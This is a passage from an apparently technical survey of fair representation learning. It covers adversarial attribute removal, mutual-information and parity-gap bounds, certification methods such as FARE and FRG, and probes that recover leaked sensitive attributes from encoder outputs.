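Whether the two entries of Z differ determines A, so I(Z;A) = 1 bit. But each entry on its own is independent of A, so logistic regression, which computes w₀ + w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ and converts the result into a probability, can't do better than outputting 1/2 for everyone. It does this when all three weights are zero. At those weights, the gradient of the average loss depends only on the averages of A − ½, (A − ½)z₁ and (A − ½)z₂. These are all zero and the loss is convex, so no other weights give a lower loss.

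The usable information for logistic regression is therefore exactly zero, so a logistic regression discriminator does not penalize the encoder for this code at any λ. A task predictor with one hidden layer can still decode A, so if A helps with the task, using the code can lower the task loss.

Even a linear decision rule can discriminate using these vectors. Suppose a lender approves everyone whose vector contains at least one 1 (z₁ + z₂ ≥ 1). The lender approves all of group 1 and half of group 0, a parity gap of 0.5. Logistic regression can't benefit from the same rule. If it gives (0, 1) and (1, 0) a high probability of belonging to group 1 and (0, 0) a low one, it must give an even higher probability to (1, 1), which belongs to group 0. The logarithmic loss from that confident mistake outweighs the gain from the three correct answers.

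### The guarantee that remains

A discriminator limited to a set of decision rules F can still bound the parity gap of every downstream predictor in F. A rule's parity gap is the absolute difference between the rates at which it outputs 1 in the two groups. If the discriminator is the rule in F with the largest gap, and that gap is δ, then no rule in F has a gap above δ. Madras and colleagues used this argument in 2018, with an adversary whose loss gives the two groups equal weight.

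For a discriminator with logarithmic loss, such as the one Edwards and Storkey used, the guarantee needs an extra condition. For every rule in F, V must contain all the discriminators that output one probability for the people the rule approves and another for those it refuses. The best of these does as well as someone who knows only the decision, so

I(Ŷ;A) ≤ I_V(Z → A) for every decision Ŷ made by a rule in F.

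Logistic regression does not meet this condition for linear decision rules, which is why the lender in the last example could discriminate. If V also included discriminators that output one probability above a linear threshold and another below it, the usable information in that example would be at least 0.31 bits.

This guarantee suits a bank that uses only linear scorecards and can train a larger discriminator to cover them. It is of little use to a data owner who sells vectors, because the buyer can choose any model. Even a buyer who uses a linear rule could add the product of the vector's two entries as a third input, which takes the decision outside F. The guarantee also requires the best discriminator in the class, which neural network training may not find.

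### An encoder that outruns the discriminator

When training alternates between the two networks, the discriminator is always slightly out of date. If the encoder swaps its two codes, as in the earlier example, ε jumps to 4.61 nats. This is several times the entropy of the attribute, so the bound no longer limits how much information the representation can contain about it. Moyer and colleagues suggest over-training the adversary to keep it closer to the optimum.

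Roy and Boddeti (2019), in *Mitigating Information Leakage in Image Representations*, trace the problem to the encoder's loss, which depends only on the probability the discriminator assigns to the true group. If there are three groups and the first is the true one, outputs of (0.33, 0.17, 0.5) and (0.33, 0.33, 0.33) give the encoder the same loss, although the first output is more informative. The encoder does even better when the discriminator is confidently wrong, as it is just after a swap.

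They propose that the encoder instead maximise the entropy of the discriminator's output, which brings that output as close as possible to equal probabilities for all groups. The discriminator still learns to predict the true group. In the example of swapped codes, the outputs (0.99, 0.01) and (0.01, 0.99) both have an entropy of 0.056 nats, so swapping does not improve the encoder's objective. The encoder's updates also no longer need the person's true group, which helps when some records lack it.

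When the discriminator is optimal, the two objectives are identical, because the average entropy of its output and its average negative log-probability both equal H(A | Z). The change therefore affects training only away from the optimum. In a small game with one weight per player, Roy and Boddeti held the predictor's weight at zero and updated the other two players simultaneously. The encoder and discriminator circled the stationary point under the original objective but converged to it under the entropy objective.

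The remedy does not reveal information that the discriminator has missed. If the discriminator relies on the first entry of the vector, the encoder can hold that entry at a value where the discriminator outputs 1/2 and put gender in the second entry. Roy and Boddeti also state that, when the label and the attribute are independent, the best encoder makes an optimal discriminator output equal probabilities, but this is true only if the groups are equally large. If two thirds of the people are men and the vectors are invariant, the optimal discriminator gives each person a 2/3 probability of being a man.

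On artificial data with four clusters, a new adversary trained on the frozen vectors had an accuracy of 70% with the original objective and 63% with the entropy objective. On Xie and colleagues' face photographs, the entropy objective reduced the adversary's accuracy at identifying the lighting from 57% to 40%, where random guessing would score 20%, with no loss of accuracy at identifying the person. On Adult, the adversary's accuracy at predicting sex was 67.7% with the original objective and 65.5% with the entropy objective. Always guessing "male" scores about 67%, so these figures don't show which objective hides sex better.

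The largest difference appears in a table of earlier papers' results in *Learning Private Representations through Entropy-based Adversarial Training* (Klein and Nabi, 2025). The images come from CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes grouped into 20 superclasses of five. The task is to predict an image's superclass while hiding its class.

| CIFAR-100 | Superclass accuracy | Attacker's accuracy for the class |
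|---|---|---|
| Original objective | 74% | 80% |
| Entropy objective | 71% | 16% |

Under the original objective, the attacker identified the exact class more often than the model's predictor identified the superclass. Since the class determines the superclass, the attacker would also have predicted the superclass more accurately than the predictor did. Under the entropy objective, the attacker's accuracy of 16% is close to what predicting the superclass alone would allow. Someone who identifies the superclass correctly 71% of the time and then guesses among its five classes is right 14% of the time.

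### Games with a computable optimum

*On the Global Optima of Kernelized Adversarial Representation Learning* (Sadeghi, Yu and Boddeti, 2019) shows that the optimal encoder has an exact formula when the encoder, predictor and adversary are all linear and use squared error. The optimal adversary is then an ordinary linear regression. Substituting it into the encoder's objective gives a function that is neither convex nor differentiable, but its global minimum can be computed from the eigenvectors of a matrix, as in the trade-off calculation of the previous section.

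The encoder keeps the directions in the data whose usefulness for the task outweighs their leakage. In the kernel version, the encoder first applies non-linear functions to the data, but the adversary is still linear in Z.

The adversary in this game is always the best linear one, so no training error remains. But the guarantee covers only linear adversaries with squared error. In the xor example, neither entry covaries with A, so the encoder would incur no penalty for keeping both.

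To see whether a stronger model could recover the attribute, Sadeghi and colleagues trained a new network with 64 hidden units on the vectors. On Adult, it predicted gender with 67.4% accuracy, the same as always guessing the larger group, while income prediction was 84.1% accurate. The encoder had reduced 14 input features to a single number and gave gender almost no weight. On the German credit records, the new network's accuracy in predicting age was within 0.1 percentage points of always guessing the larger age group.

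These results are encouraging, but when the groups are unequal in size, an accuracy equal to the guess rate does not imply zero information. Suppose half of the people share one vector and the other half share another, and that men make up 80% of the first half and 55% of the second. The best guess is "male" for both vectors, so a probe's accuracy is 67.5%, the overall share of men. But the vectors contain 0.05 bits of information about gender, and a lender who approves only people with the first vector has a parity gap of 0.28. Cross-entropy and AUC are both better measures than accuracy here because they would reveal the difference between the two vectors.

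### Finite data

With a finite sample, the optimal discriminator is the wrong target. Arora, Ge and colleagues (2017), in *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)*, consider two samples of m points from the same d-dimensional normal distribution. When log m is much smaller than d, the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the samples is almost certainly log 2, its maximum, even though the true divergence is zero. In so many dimensions, even the closest pair of points is far apart. The samples share no points, so a discriminator that memorises both samples can tell them apart perfectly. Adding a little noise hardly changes this.

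Now suppose one sample is the vectors of women and the other the vectors of men. The encoder is exactly invariant, so a probe tested on new users would be right half the time, but the information over the training users is H(A), as in Bose and Hamilton's lookup table. A discriminator with unlimited capacity would continue to penalise the encoder after the encoder had become invariant, and could push it away from that solution.

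Limiting the discriminator's size prevents this kind of memorisation. Arora and colleagues define the neural network distance between two distributions as the largest difference in average output that any network in a given class achieves. For the two groups' vectors, this distance is the largest parity gap that any predictor in the class can have, which is δ in the guarantee above. They prove that on the order of n log n / η² examples are enough to estimate the distance to within η, where n is the number of parameters in the network. Engineers can therefore estimate δ from a realistic amount of data, which they cannot do for I(Z;A) in high dimensions.

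The same analysis shows that a network with n parameters can barely distinguish a distribution from a fixed list of about n log n / η² points drawn from it, no matter how much data the network receives. An encoder could give every woman a vector from such a list and every man a new random vector. The two groups' vectors would never coincide, so I(Z;A) would equal H(A), and anyone with the list could identify everyone's gender. But no predictor of that size would have a parity gap much above η. Ordinary training is unlikely to produce this encoder, but the example shows that more data cannot make up for a discriminator that is too small.

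### What new probes recover

Elazar and Goldberg (2018) gave the standard demonstration of the problem in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*. They trained recurrent networks on about 160,000 tweets to predict either the sentiment of a tweet's emoji (positive or negative) or whether the tweet mentioned another user. They also trained an adversary to predict the tweet author's race, gender or age from the networks' vector representations of the tweets. The race labels were another model's estimates, based on location and wording. Each dataset was balanced, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

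During training, the adversary's accuracy settled around 50%. After 50 passes through the data in the emoji task, it predicted race with 49.0% accuracy. Elazar and Goldberg then froze the encoder and trained a new attacker with the same architecture on the same data, which reached 56.0%. The last column of the table converts the attacker's accuracy into a lower bound on the information the representation contains about the sensitive attribute.

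| Task and attribute | Attacker, no adversary in training | Attacker, adversary in training | Information left, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emoji, race | 64.5% | 56.0% | 0.010 bits |
| Mention, race | 71.5% | 63.1% | 0.050 bits |
| Mention, gender | 60.1% | 58.5% | 0.021 bits |
| Mention, age | 59.4% | 57.3% | 0.015 bits |

The test sets had 10,000 tweets, so the standard error is about half a percentage point, and chance cannot explain the results. Adversarial training removed some information in every case, but a decision-maker who approved everyone the attacker assigned to one group would still have a parity gap of 0.12 to 0.26.

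Overfitting by the encoder does not explain the leak. When Elazar and Goldberg trained attackers on 90% of the training tweets and tested them on the other 10%, accuracy was between 58.1% and 64.3%, so the attributes were still detectable in the data the adversary had trained on. In the emoji task, an attacker that used 166,000 tweets the encoder had never seen reached 59.7%, compared with 56.0% on the original data. A probe should therefore use new data, because the encoder's training data can understate the leak.

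Raising λ did not reliably lower the attacker's accuracy. In the emoji task, increasing λ from 1 to 3 raised the accuracy for race from 56.0% to 60.2%, and at 5 the model no longer learned the task. For age, a λ of 5 lowered the attacker's accuracy from 57.3% to 53.2%. Using five adversaries at once lowered the accuracy for race to 54.8%, but with ten the model could not learn the task. This pattern fits the bound with ε, in which a larger λ helps only as long as the discriminator stays close to optimal as the encoder changes.

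Moyer and colleagues found a much larger leak when they repeated Xie and colleagues' experiment on Adult. A new three-layer probe predicted gender with 88.8% accuracy, compared with 67.5% for always guessing the larger group, although the adversary trained alongside the encoder had predicted gender badly. The probe's accuracy implies that the representation contains at least 0.40 of the 0.91 bits of information about gender. Roy and Boddeti report only 67.7% for the same method and dataset, so the size of the leak seems to depend on details of the training or the probe. Moyer and colleagues could not reproduce Xie and colleagues' low figure from the published description. They suspect that their training got stuck in poor solutions or that they accidentally built a stronger probe.

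Recent work still often relies on the discriminator used in training to check whether information has been removed. Paul, Ferrari and colleagues (2026), in *Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability*, train a network to predict the age of mice from gene activity while hiding attributes such as tissue type. The discriminator's loss rose and then levelled off, and its predictions correlated less with the true attributes. They take this as evidence that the encoder suppresses the information, but they acknowledge that such representations may still leak. A rising loss is weak evidence because swapped codes also raise it.

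In some recent tests, new probes recovered little. Klein and Nabi train an encoder to describe faces in celebrity photographs while hiding who the person is. Their variant of the entropy objective puts extra weight on confusing each person with the most similar-looking people. The encoder splits its output into two parts, and they discard the part meant to hold the private information. A new probe identified fewer than 1% of the faces, while the model predicted facial attributes with 90% accuracy. Klein and Nabi list the ideal identification rate as below 0.1%, so some information may remain. Their result on Adult is less convincing. The probe predicted gender with 62% accuracy, below the 67% available from always guessing "male", so the result is better evidence of a weak probe than of vectors that hide gender.

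*FairNVT* (Tang, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) uses random noise instead of an adversary. On celebrity photographs, its model computes one vector for the task of detecting smiles and another for gender. It adds noise to the gender vector and joins the two into a combined vector. An attacker who can repeatedly request the combined vector for the same photograph can average out the noise. With 50 draws, an attacker predicted gender with 92.5% accuracy.

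The attacker's 52.1% accuracy with a single draw makes the removal of gender information look more complete than it was. An attacker given only the task vector predicted gender with 68.3% accuracy. The combined vector contains the task vector unchanged, so a probe could have reached the same accuracy by ignoring the noisy entries. Tang and colleagues also tried attackers with three and ten hidden layers on the combined vector, but these missed the same information, scoring 52.2% and 52.4%.

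## How much disparity a small amount of information allows, and how to certify it

Trained encoders usually leave some information about the sensitive attribute in their vectors. In the earlier lender example, the parity gap was 0.20 with 0.020 nats of information. Pinsker's inequality limits how large the gap can be for a given amount of information, and the limit also depends on group sizes.

### From information to the parity gap

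Let π be group 1's share of the population, let p₀ and p₁ be the distributions of Z in the two groups, and let p = (1 − π)p₀ + πp₁ be its distribution in the whole population. The Kullback-Leibler divergence, KL(p₁ ‖ p) = Σ p₁ log(p₁/p), measures how far p₁ is from p and is zero only when they are the same. Mutual information is the average divergence of the groups from the population:

I(Z;A) = (1 − π) · KL(p₀ ‖ p) + π · KL(p₁ ‖ p).

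By Pinsker's inequality, a divergence in nats is at least twice the square of the total variation distance, TV. Since p is a mixture of the two groups, p₀ lies at a distance of π · TV(p₀, p₁) from it, and p₁ at a distance of (1 − π) · TV(p₀, p₁). Hence

I(Z;A) ≥ 2(1 − π)π² · TV² + 2π(1 − π)² · TV² = 2π(1 − π) · TV².

No predictor on Z can have a parity gap above TV(p₀, p₁), so

parity gap ≤ √( I(Z;A) / (2π(1 − π)) ).

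| Share of the smaller group | Largest gap at 0.0001 nats | At 0.001 nats | At 0.01 nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.014 | 0.045 | 0.14 |
| 20% | 0.018 | 0.056 | 0.18 |
| 5% | 0.032 | 0.10 | 0.32 |
| 1% | 0.071 | 0.22 | 0.71 |

Small groups have weaker protection because mutual information is an average over people. A group that makes up 5% of the population contributes little to that average, even if its members get very different vectors from everyone else.

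The bound is close to exact. In the lender example, where the groups are balanced and the information is 0.0201 nats, the bound allows a gap of 0.2007 and the actual gap is 0.20. No representation with that much information about two equally large groups can have a gap larger than 0.20. This is because the best possible probe is right for a share (1 + TV)/2 of people, and the previous section's formula for converting a probe's accuracy into information gives exactly 0.0201 nats at 60% accuracy. If a group makes up 5% of people and a lender approves 70% of its members and 38% of everyone else, the gap is 0.32 and the decision carries just under 0.01 nats about the group.

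The square root also means that the guaranteed bound on the gap shrinks only like 1/√λ, although the bound on the information shrinks like 1/λ. With a binary label, logarithmic loss and an optimal discriminator, the theorem bounds I(Z;A) by 0.693/λ nats. At λ = 1,000 this allows a gap of up to 0.037 for balanced groups and 0.085 when one group is 5%. To guarantee a gap of at most 0.01, λ would have to be about 14,000 in the first case and 73,000 in the second.

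### A sharper bound and a factor of two

Papers that penalised I(Z;A) often justified it with the data-processing inequality, which gives no figure for the gap. Gupta, Ferber and colleagues (2021), in *Controllable Guarantees for Fair Outcomes via Contrastive Information Estimation*, supplied one by using a refinement of Pinsker's inequality. Write Δ for the parity gap and v for Σ |p₁ − p₀|, which is twice the total variation distance. The refinement replaces Pinsker's v²/2 with

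f(v) = the larger of log((2 + v)/(2 − v)) − 2v/(2 + v) and v²/2 + v⁴/36 + v⁶/288.

Their theorem, as printed, is

I(Z;A) ≥ (1 − π) · f(πΔ) + π · f((1 − π)Δ).

This is true but about twice as loose as it needs to be. The proof uses Δ ≤ v, although the gap cannot exceed v/2. At 0.01 nats with balanced groups, the printed theorem allows a gap of 0.28, while Pinsker's inequality already gives 0.14. With Δ ≤ v/2, the same proof yields

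I(Z;A) ≥ (1 − π) · f(2πΔ) + π · f(2(1 − π)Δ),

which is sharper than Pinsker's bound, though not by much. At 0.01 nats and a group of 5%, it lowers the limit from 0.324 to 0.321. At 0.2 nats with balanced groups, the limit falls from 0.632 to 0.625, and the exact one is 0.610.

Gupta and colleagues also cover attributes with more than two values, using the share of the smallest group. A tighter limit for any two groups i and j comes from ignoring everyone else, since the information that distinguishes these two groups cannot exceed the total:

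gap between i and j ≤ √( I(Z;A) · (πᵢ + πⱼ) / (2πᵢπⱼ) ).

Two groups of 5% each could therefore have a gap of 0.45 at 0.01 nats.

Luo and colleagues considered building guarantees on such bounds and found them too loose in practice. The factor of two may explain part of this, but much looseness is unavoidable because the same amount of information can produce very different gaps. Suppose an encoder reveals the group of 1.44% of people, chosen at random, and gives everyone else the same vector. With balanced groups, the representation carries 0.01 nats of information about the group, but no predictor using it can have a gap above 0.0144, a tenth of the limit. An upper bound on the information can therefore rule out large gaps, but the amount of information is a poor estimate of the gap.

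### Information does not shrink with distance

Two groups' vectors can be very close together and still show exactly which group each person belongs to. Let the encoder output Z = cA, where c is a small positive number, so that one group is at 0 and the other at c. I(Z;A) equals H(A), its maximum, for every positive c, and is zero only when c is zero. A lender who approves everyone with Z above c/2 has a parity gap of 1, however small c is.

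Gupta and colleagues found a version of this when they tested adversarial methods with deterministic encoders, including Roy and Boddeti's. A classifier trained directly on the vectors could not predict the sensitive attribute. After standard scaling, which subtracts each column's mean and divides by its standard deviation, a classifier no more complex than the original adversary predicted the attribute easily. Some of these models led to larger parity gaps than a network trained without regard for fairness. Standard scaling is a routine step before training a classifier, so a downstream user could expose the attribute without meaning to.

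The distance between representations matters again when the encoder adds random noise. If Z = cA plus normal noise with standard deviation s, the largest possible gap depends only on the ratio c/s, so rescaling the vectors does not change it. The gap is 0.04 when the ratio is 0.1 and 0.38 when the ratio is 1. Most penalties that upper-bound the information therefore assume an encoder that draws Z at random from a distribution q(z | x), usually a normal distribution whose mean and spread depend on the person's data.

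### Penalties that bound the information from above

A discriminator's success gives only a lower bound on I(Z;A), and a limit on the parity gap needs an upper one. Song and colleagues use the simplest. Let r(z) be any fixed distribution, such as a standard normal. Then

I(Z;A) ≤ I(Z; X, A) ≤ E[ KL( q(z | x, a) ‖ r(z) ) ].

The right-hand side, which Song and colleagues call C₁, is easy to compute and requires no adversary. However, it limits all the information in the vectors, including the useful part. If C₁ is 0.01 nats, the parity gap is at most 0.14 for balanced groups, but by the same inequality no classifier can predict any balanced yes-or-no label from Z with more than about 57% accuracy. Song and colleagues therefore recommend C₁ when a guarantee matters more than keeping information. They add a second constraint, C₂, which uses an adversary and tracks I(Z;A) more closely. C₂ is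 an upper bound only if the adversary is optimal. Otherwise it can underestimate I(Z;A) by the adversary's error, the ε of the previous section.

Moyer and colleagues found a way to spare the useful information. If the encoder receives only X, then

I(Z;A) = I(Z;X) − I(Z;X | A).

A representation can hold a lot of information about X and still have a small difference, provided that the information remains when A is known. To turn this into a penalty, they train a decoder r that reconstructs X from both Z and A. No decoder can have an average negative log-probability below H(X | Z, A), which gives

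I(Z;A) ≤ I(Z;X) − E[log r(X | Z, A)] − H(X | A).

The decoder receives A directly, so storing A in Z raises I(Z;X) without improving the reconstruction. The encoder can therefore lower the penalty by leaving A out of Z. The average divergence between the distributions of Z for different people in the same batch in turn gives an upper bound on I(Z;X).

The last term, H(X | A), is the entropy of the data within each group. It does not depend on the encoder, so training can ignore it. But nobody knows its value for realistic data, so the penalty can show that I(Z;A) is probably falling but not how large it is. The method also left a good deal of information about gender in the representation in the paper's own test on the Adult census records. A new probe predicted gender with 77.6% accuracy, about ten percentage points better than always guessing the larger group, which implies at least 0.14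 bits of remaining information. The probe still found much less information than it did in vectors from adversarial training, and income prediction was slightly better.

Gupta and colleagues removed the unknown constant. They start from the same difference but estimate I(Z;X | A) by a matching game. For each person, a network gives a positive score s to the pairing of that person's data with each of M vectors, all from the same group and one of them the person's own. The estimate is

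E[ log( score for the person's own vector / average score over all M vectors ) ],

which never exceeds I(Z;X | A) on average. They subtract it from Song and colleagues' type of bound on I(Z;X), and the result is an upper bound on I(Z;A) that uses only quantities an engineer can estimate from samples. Its main weakness is that the estimate cannot exceed log M, because the person's own vector is part of the average. With 100 vectors this is 4.6 nats. If the representation contains more than that about X within each group, the penalty overstates the information about A.

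Gupta and colleagues doubled the weight of the subtracted term because this worked better in practice. The resulting penalty can be lower than I(Z;A), so it no longer has the guarantee. An engineer could still compute the unweighted bound after training.

Their experiments used Adult, with gender as the attribute, and the Heritage health records of about 51,000 patients, with nine age bands. They scored each method by the area of accuracy and parity combinations it made available, where 1 is the maximum:

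| Method | Adult | Health records |
|---|---|---|
| Gupta and colleagues | 0.307 | 0.319 |
| Song and colleagues | 0.251 | 0.202 |
| Moyer and colleagues | 0.182 | 0.191 |
| Roy and Boddeti | 0.144 | 0 |

The advantage also held for other downstream classifiers. In contrast, some representations from the adversarial method of Madras and colleagues had small gaps with logistic regression but larger ones with neural networks or random forests. We would expect this if the adversary had removed only the information it could use.

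### An upper bound that needs a good discriminator

Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2020), in *CLUB*, proposed an upper bound that works with an ordinary discriminator. Applied to fairness, it compares the log-probability of each person's true group with that of a randomly chosen person's group:

CLUB = E[log p(A | Z)] − E[log p(A′ | Z)],

where A′ is drawn independently of Z. The difference between this quantity and I(Z;A) is the average over A′ of log p(A′) − E[log p(A′ | Z)]. Since the logarithm is concave, the average of a logarithm cannot exceed the logarithm of the average, and the difference is never negative. In the 60/40 example, CLUB is 0.041 nats, about twice the true 0.020.

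The proof that CLUB is an upper bound on I(Z;A) requires the true conditional probabilities, which a discriminator only approximates. A discriminator that outputs 1/2 for everyone makes CLUB zero, even when the encoder outputs the attribute itself. Cheng and colleagues show that the learned version remains an upper bound if the discriminator's joint distribution is closer to the true one than to a distribution in which Z and A are independent. The constant discriminator doesn't meet this condition. When the condition fails, the learned version differs from I(Z;A) by no more than the discriminator's error. So with a poor discriminator, CLUB can miss information about A that remains in Z, as adversarial training can.

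Other estimators of mutual information, such as MINE and InfoNCE, train a network to maximize a lower bound on it. This works when the aim is to increase information, because the true value is at least as high as the bound. When the aim is to reduce information, the estimate can fall while the true value stays the same, which is also the weakness of a discriminator. *FairEnc* gives this argument for preferring an upper bound such as CLUB.

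The paper's experiment does not test the argument, because it includes neither MINE nor InfoNCE. It compares CLUB with the system's own estimate of mutual information, which is calculated from the average similarity of each group's images to each of 64 learned reference vectors. Over three training runs, the average parity gap was 8.2 percentage points with CLUB (standard deviation 4.0) and 5.1 with the reference vectors (standard deviation 1.2). With so few runs, the difference could easily be due to chance.

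The reference-vector estimate is also a lower bound, apart from sampling error. The similarities act as probabilities of choosing a reference vector, so the choice is a randomised function of Z. By the data-processing inequality, it cannot contain more information about A than Z does. The estimator that did better in the experiment is therefore a lower bound, the kind *FairEnc* warns against. A lower bound can work if it stays close to the true mutual information during training, but being a lower bound does not ensure this.

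### Certificates from counting

A penalty guides training, but a data owner who sells vectors also needs a figure to give to buyers or regulators. *FARE* (Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues, 2022) defines a practical certificate as a number T, computed from a finite dataset, such that with high probability no downstream classifier has a parity gap above T. This bound must hold for any type of classifier and any data distribution. T must also be below 1 on real datasets to be informative, since no parity gap can exceed 1.

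The largest possible gap, TV, can be calculated from the balanced accuracy of the best possible adversary. This accuracy, the average of the adversary's accuracies on the two groups, is (1 + TV)/2. The best adversary assigns each vector to the group in which it is more likely, so finding it requires the probability density of Z in each group. Nobody can compute these densities for a neural encoder with continuous vectors, and an adversary found by training may be less accurate than the best one by an unknown amount.

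Jovanović and colleagues avoid the problem by limiting the encoder to k different output vectors. Their method, also called FARE, trains a decision tree, which sorts people by a series of simple questions, and gives everyone in the same leaf the same vector. The training algorithm selects questions to make each leaf as uniform as possible in the label and as mixed as possible in the sensitive attribute, with a weight that sets the balance between the two. In one small tree trained on US census data, everyone over 24 with at least a bachelor's degree and a job in management, business or science gets the same vector.

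With finitely many vectors, the best adversary's balanced accuracy is a sum over cells:

Σ P(zᵢ) · max( P(A = 0 | zᵢ) / (2P(A = 0)), P(A = 1 | zᵢ) / (2P(A = 1)) ).

Every term is a proportion that one can estimate by counting people. FARE replaces the estimates with upper limits in three steps:

- From the training data, it computes confidence limits for each group's share of the population.
- From separate validation data, it computes the highest plausible share of each group in every cell, and from these an upper limit tᵢ for the cell's maximum.
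- From test data, it averages tᵢ over people and adds a margin for the uncertainty about how common each cell is.

If the result is S, the certificate is T = 2S − 1. The three steps share a total error probability of 5%.

The certificate allows for sampling error, so it exceeds the measured gap even for a perfectly invariant encoder. Suppose the groups are equally large and there are ten cells, each with 500 validation records per group. If the second step may fail 4% of the time, T is about 0.09. With 50 records per group in each cell, T rises to about 0.3. A finer tree keeps more information about people, which can make predictions more accurate, but it leaves fewer records in each cell, which loosens the certificate.

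On the health records, with age as the attribute, a classifier trained on one FARE representation reached 79.3% accuracy with a measured gap of 0.262. The representation's certificate was 0.391. Jovanović and colleagues then trained 24 other classifiers on the same representation, half of them to be as unfair as possible. Some had clearly larger gaps than the original classifier, but all stayed below 0.391. The certificate is therefore more useful to a buyer than the measured gap, although it allows a gap of up to 0.391, which is a lot of disparity.

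Certificates were much looser in some transfer tests, which used the vectors to predict medical conditions. Among representations with measured gaps of at most 0.05, the certificates ranged from 0.12 to 0.57. The restriction to finitely many vectors also reduced accuracy on some of these tasks. For one condition, with a permitted measured gap of 0.20, FARE reached 67.4% accuracy, while the best competing method reached 73.0%. On the census data, accuracy was at most 1.5 percentage points lower than with the unmodified data.

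The counting procedure does not depend on the decision tree. An engineer could divide the output of an adversarially trained encoder into cells, release only the cell each input falls in, and certify the result with the same three steps. Jovanović and colleagues tried ordinary clustering of the data as the encoder, and they expect such methods to do poorly because clustering ignores the sensitive attribute. Clustering might do better on the output of an adversarially trained encoder, where the groups are already harder to tell apart.

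### Certificates from a separate adversary

Luo and colleagues' method, FRG, keeps the vectors continuous. It lets the user choose both the largest permitted gap and the permitted failure rate, whereas FARE reports whatever certificate the data support. FRG splits the data into two parts and uses the larger one to train an encoder that reconstructs people's records while keeping its estimated gap within the limit. It then freezes the encoder and trains a new adversary to predict the sensitive attribute from the encoder's vectors.

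FRG does not use the smaller part of the data in this training. It then applies the adversary to that part and uses Student's t-test, a standard method for estimating the uncertainty of an average, to compute a confidence interval for the difference between the two groups' rates. If the whole interval lies between minus and plus the permitted gap, FRG releases the encoder. Otherwise, it returns "No Solution Found" and does not try another encoder on the same data, since repeated attempts would eventually let an unfair encoder pass by chance.

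Luo and colleagues tested the methods on Adult and the Heritage health records, both with gender as the attribute, and on Californian census records, with marital status, in five categories, as the attribute. They trained each method 20 times on different random samples, for several permitted gaps, with a permitted failure rate of 0.1. FRG stayed within the permitted gap in at least 90% of runs and returned an encoder in at least 90%.

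The evaluation of FRG compared it with six earlier methods. Four of them, CFAIR and the methods of Madras et al., Song et al. and Gupta et al., often exceeded the permitted gap on test data, even with settings that had met it on validation data. Moyer et al.'s method stayed within the limit on the main tasks for the Adult and health-record datasets. All five exceeded the limit more often when the downstream task was to predict the sensitive attribute itself, especially when the permitted gap was small. The sixth, FARE, always stayed within the limit, but the gaps it certified were often several times what the user wanted, and its predictions tended to be less accurate than FRG's.

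Part of this difference is by design, because only FARE and FRG calculate a margin for sampling error. The other methods might have failed less often if engineers had aimed for a smaller gap than the one permitted. Twenty runs are also too few to confirm a failure rate of 10%, because a method that fails at that rate has a 12% chance of no failures in 20 runs.

FRG's guarantee has three assumptions. The records must be independent draws from the population in which the vectors will be used, and the sample must be large enough for the t-test to be accurate. Luo and colleagues tried Hoeffding's inequality, which does not need a large sample, but found it too conservative. The third and most serious assumption is that the adversary has the largest possible parity gap. Bose and Hamilton's theorem assumes much the same about the adversary during training. The assumption is easier to approximate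 during testing, because the encoder no longer changes while the adversary learns. But the t-test covers only sampling uncertainty, and more held-out data cannot reveal a leak that the adversary has missed. Luo and colleagues also measured failures with trained networks, so they would not have counted a leak that such networks cannot find.

Even the most accurate possible predictor of the attribute can be the wrong adversary if its threshold is wrong. Luo and colleagues prove that the parity gap of a yes-or-no prediction equals |Cov(Ŷ, A)| / Var(A), so the adversary should maximise covariance rather than accuracy. In the earlier example with two vectors, where men made up 80% of one half and 55% of the other, the most accurate guess is "male" for everyone, which has a parity gap of zero. To find the maximum gap of 0.28, the adversary must guess "male" only where the share of men is above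 the overall 67.5%.

The choice of threshold also affects how easily an encoder passes. On Adult, the held-out part contained about 2,500 people, a third of them women. If the adversary's predictions split each group roughly in half, the margin of error is about 0.035, so the measured gap must be almost zero for the encoder to pass with a permitted gap of 0.04. If the adversary predicts "male" for nearly everyone, the margin is far smaller and the encoder passes easily, whether or not its vectors are fair.

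## Fairness criteria that zero information leaves open

Suppose that an encoder reaches its target exactly, so that I(Z;A) = 0. Every predictor on Z then satisfies demographic parity, but it can still fail most other fairness criteria. Take a firm that recruits from two equally large groups, in each of which half of the applicants can do the job. Its entry test is accurate for group 0, but for group 1 the result is a coin flip, perhaps because the test's designers tried it out only on group 0. Half of each group passes, so the result is independent of the group. An adversary has nothing to remove, and an encoder can pass the result on unchanged as Z at any λ. If the firm hires everyone who passes, its decisions look like this:

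| | Group 0 | Group 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants hired | 50% | 50% |
| Hired among those who can do the job | 100% | 50% |
| Hired among those who cannot | 0% | 50% |
| Wrong decisions | 0% | 50% |
| Able to do the job among those hired | 100% | 50% |

*Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011), published two years before the first work on fair representations, describes firms that interview enough minority candidates to satisfy an audit but take less care to invite the best ones than they do for other candidates. The minority recruits then perform worse, and the firms can cite their record to justify future discrimination, which the paper calls a self-fulfilling prophecy. A vendor who sees only invariant vectors cannot sort people by group, which makes deliberate carelessness harder. But in the earlier hiring example nobody intends harm, and the problem comes from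 the data.

### Equalised odds

In the earlier lending example, the base rates were 0.5 and 0.2, and the lender approved 35% of each group. These equal approval rates violate equalised odds even if the lender knows exactly who will repay. Of every 100 people in group 0, 50 would repay and the lender approves 35 of them, so the true positive rate is 0.7 and the false positive rate is 0. Of every 100 people in group 1, the lender approves all 20 who would repay and 15 of the 80 who would not, so the true positive rate is 1 and the false positive rate is 0.19.

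A better representation cannot fix this. Suppose the label is binary and Z is independent of A both in the whole population and among people with the same label. Let q₁(z) and q₀(z) be the probabilities of the vector z among people with positive and negative labels. These are the same in both groups, so with base rate π_a in group a,

P(z | A = a) = π_a q₁(z) + (1 − π_a) q₀(z).

Overall independence means that this probability is also the same in both groups. Subtracting one group's equation from the other's gives

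(π₀ − π₁)(q₁(z) − q₀(z)) = 0 for every z.

Either the base rates are equal, or q₁ = q₀ everywhere and Z contains no information about the label.

The proof requires a binary label. Suppose a label can take three values, with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 in group 0 and 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 in group 1. A vector that records only whether the label took the middle value meets both conditions and still carries information about the label.

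Equal base rates do not ensure equalised odds either, as the hiring example shows. Conditional mutual information measures the violation. It is the information that Z gives about A among people with the same label, averaged over labels:

I(Z;A | Y) = H(A | Y) − H(A | Y, Z).

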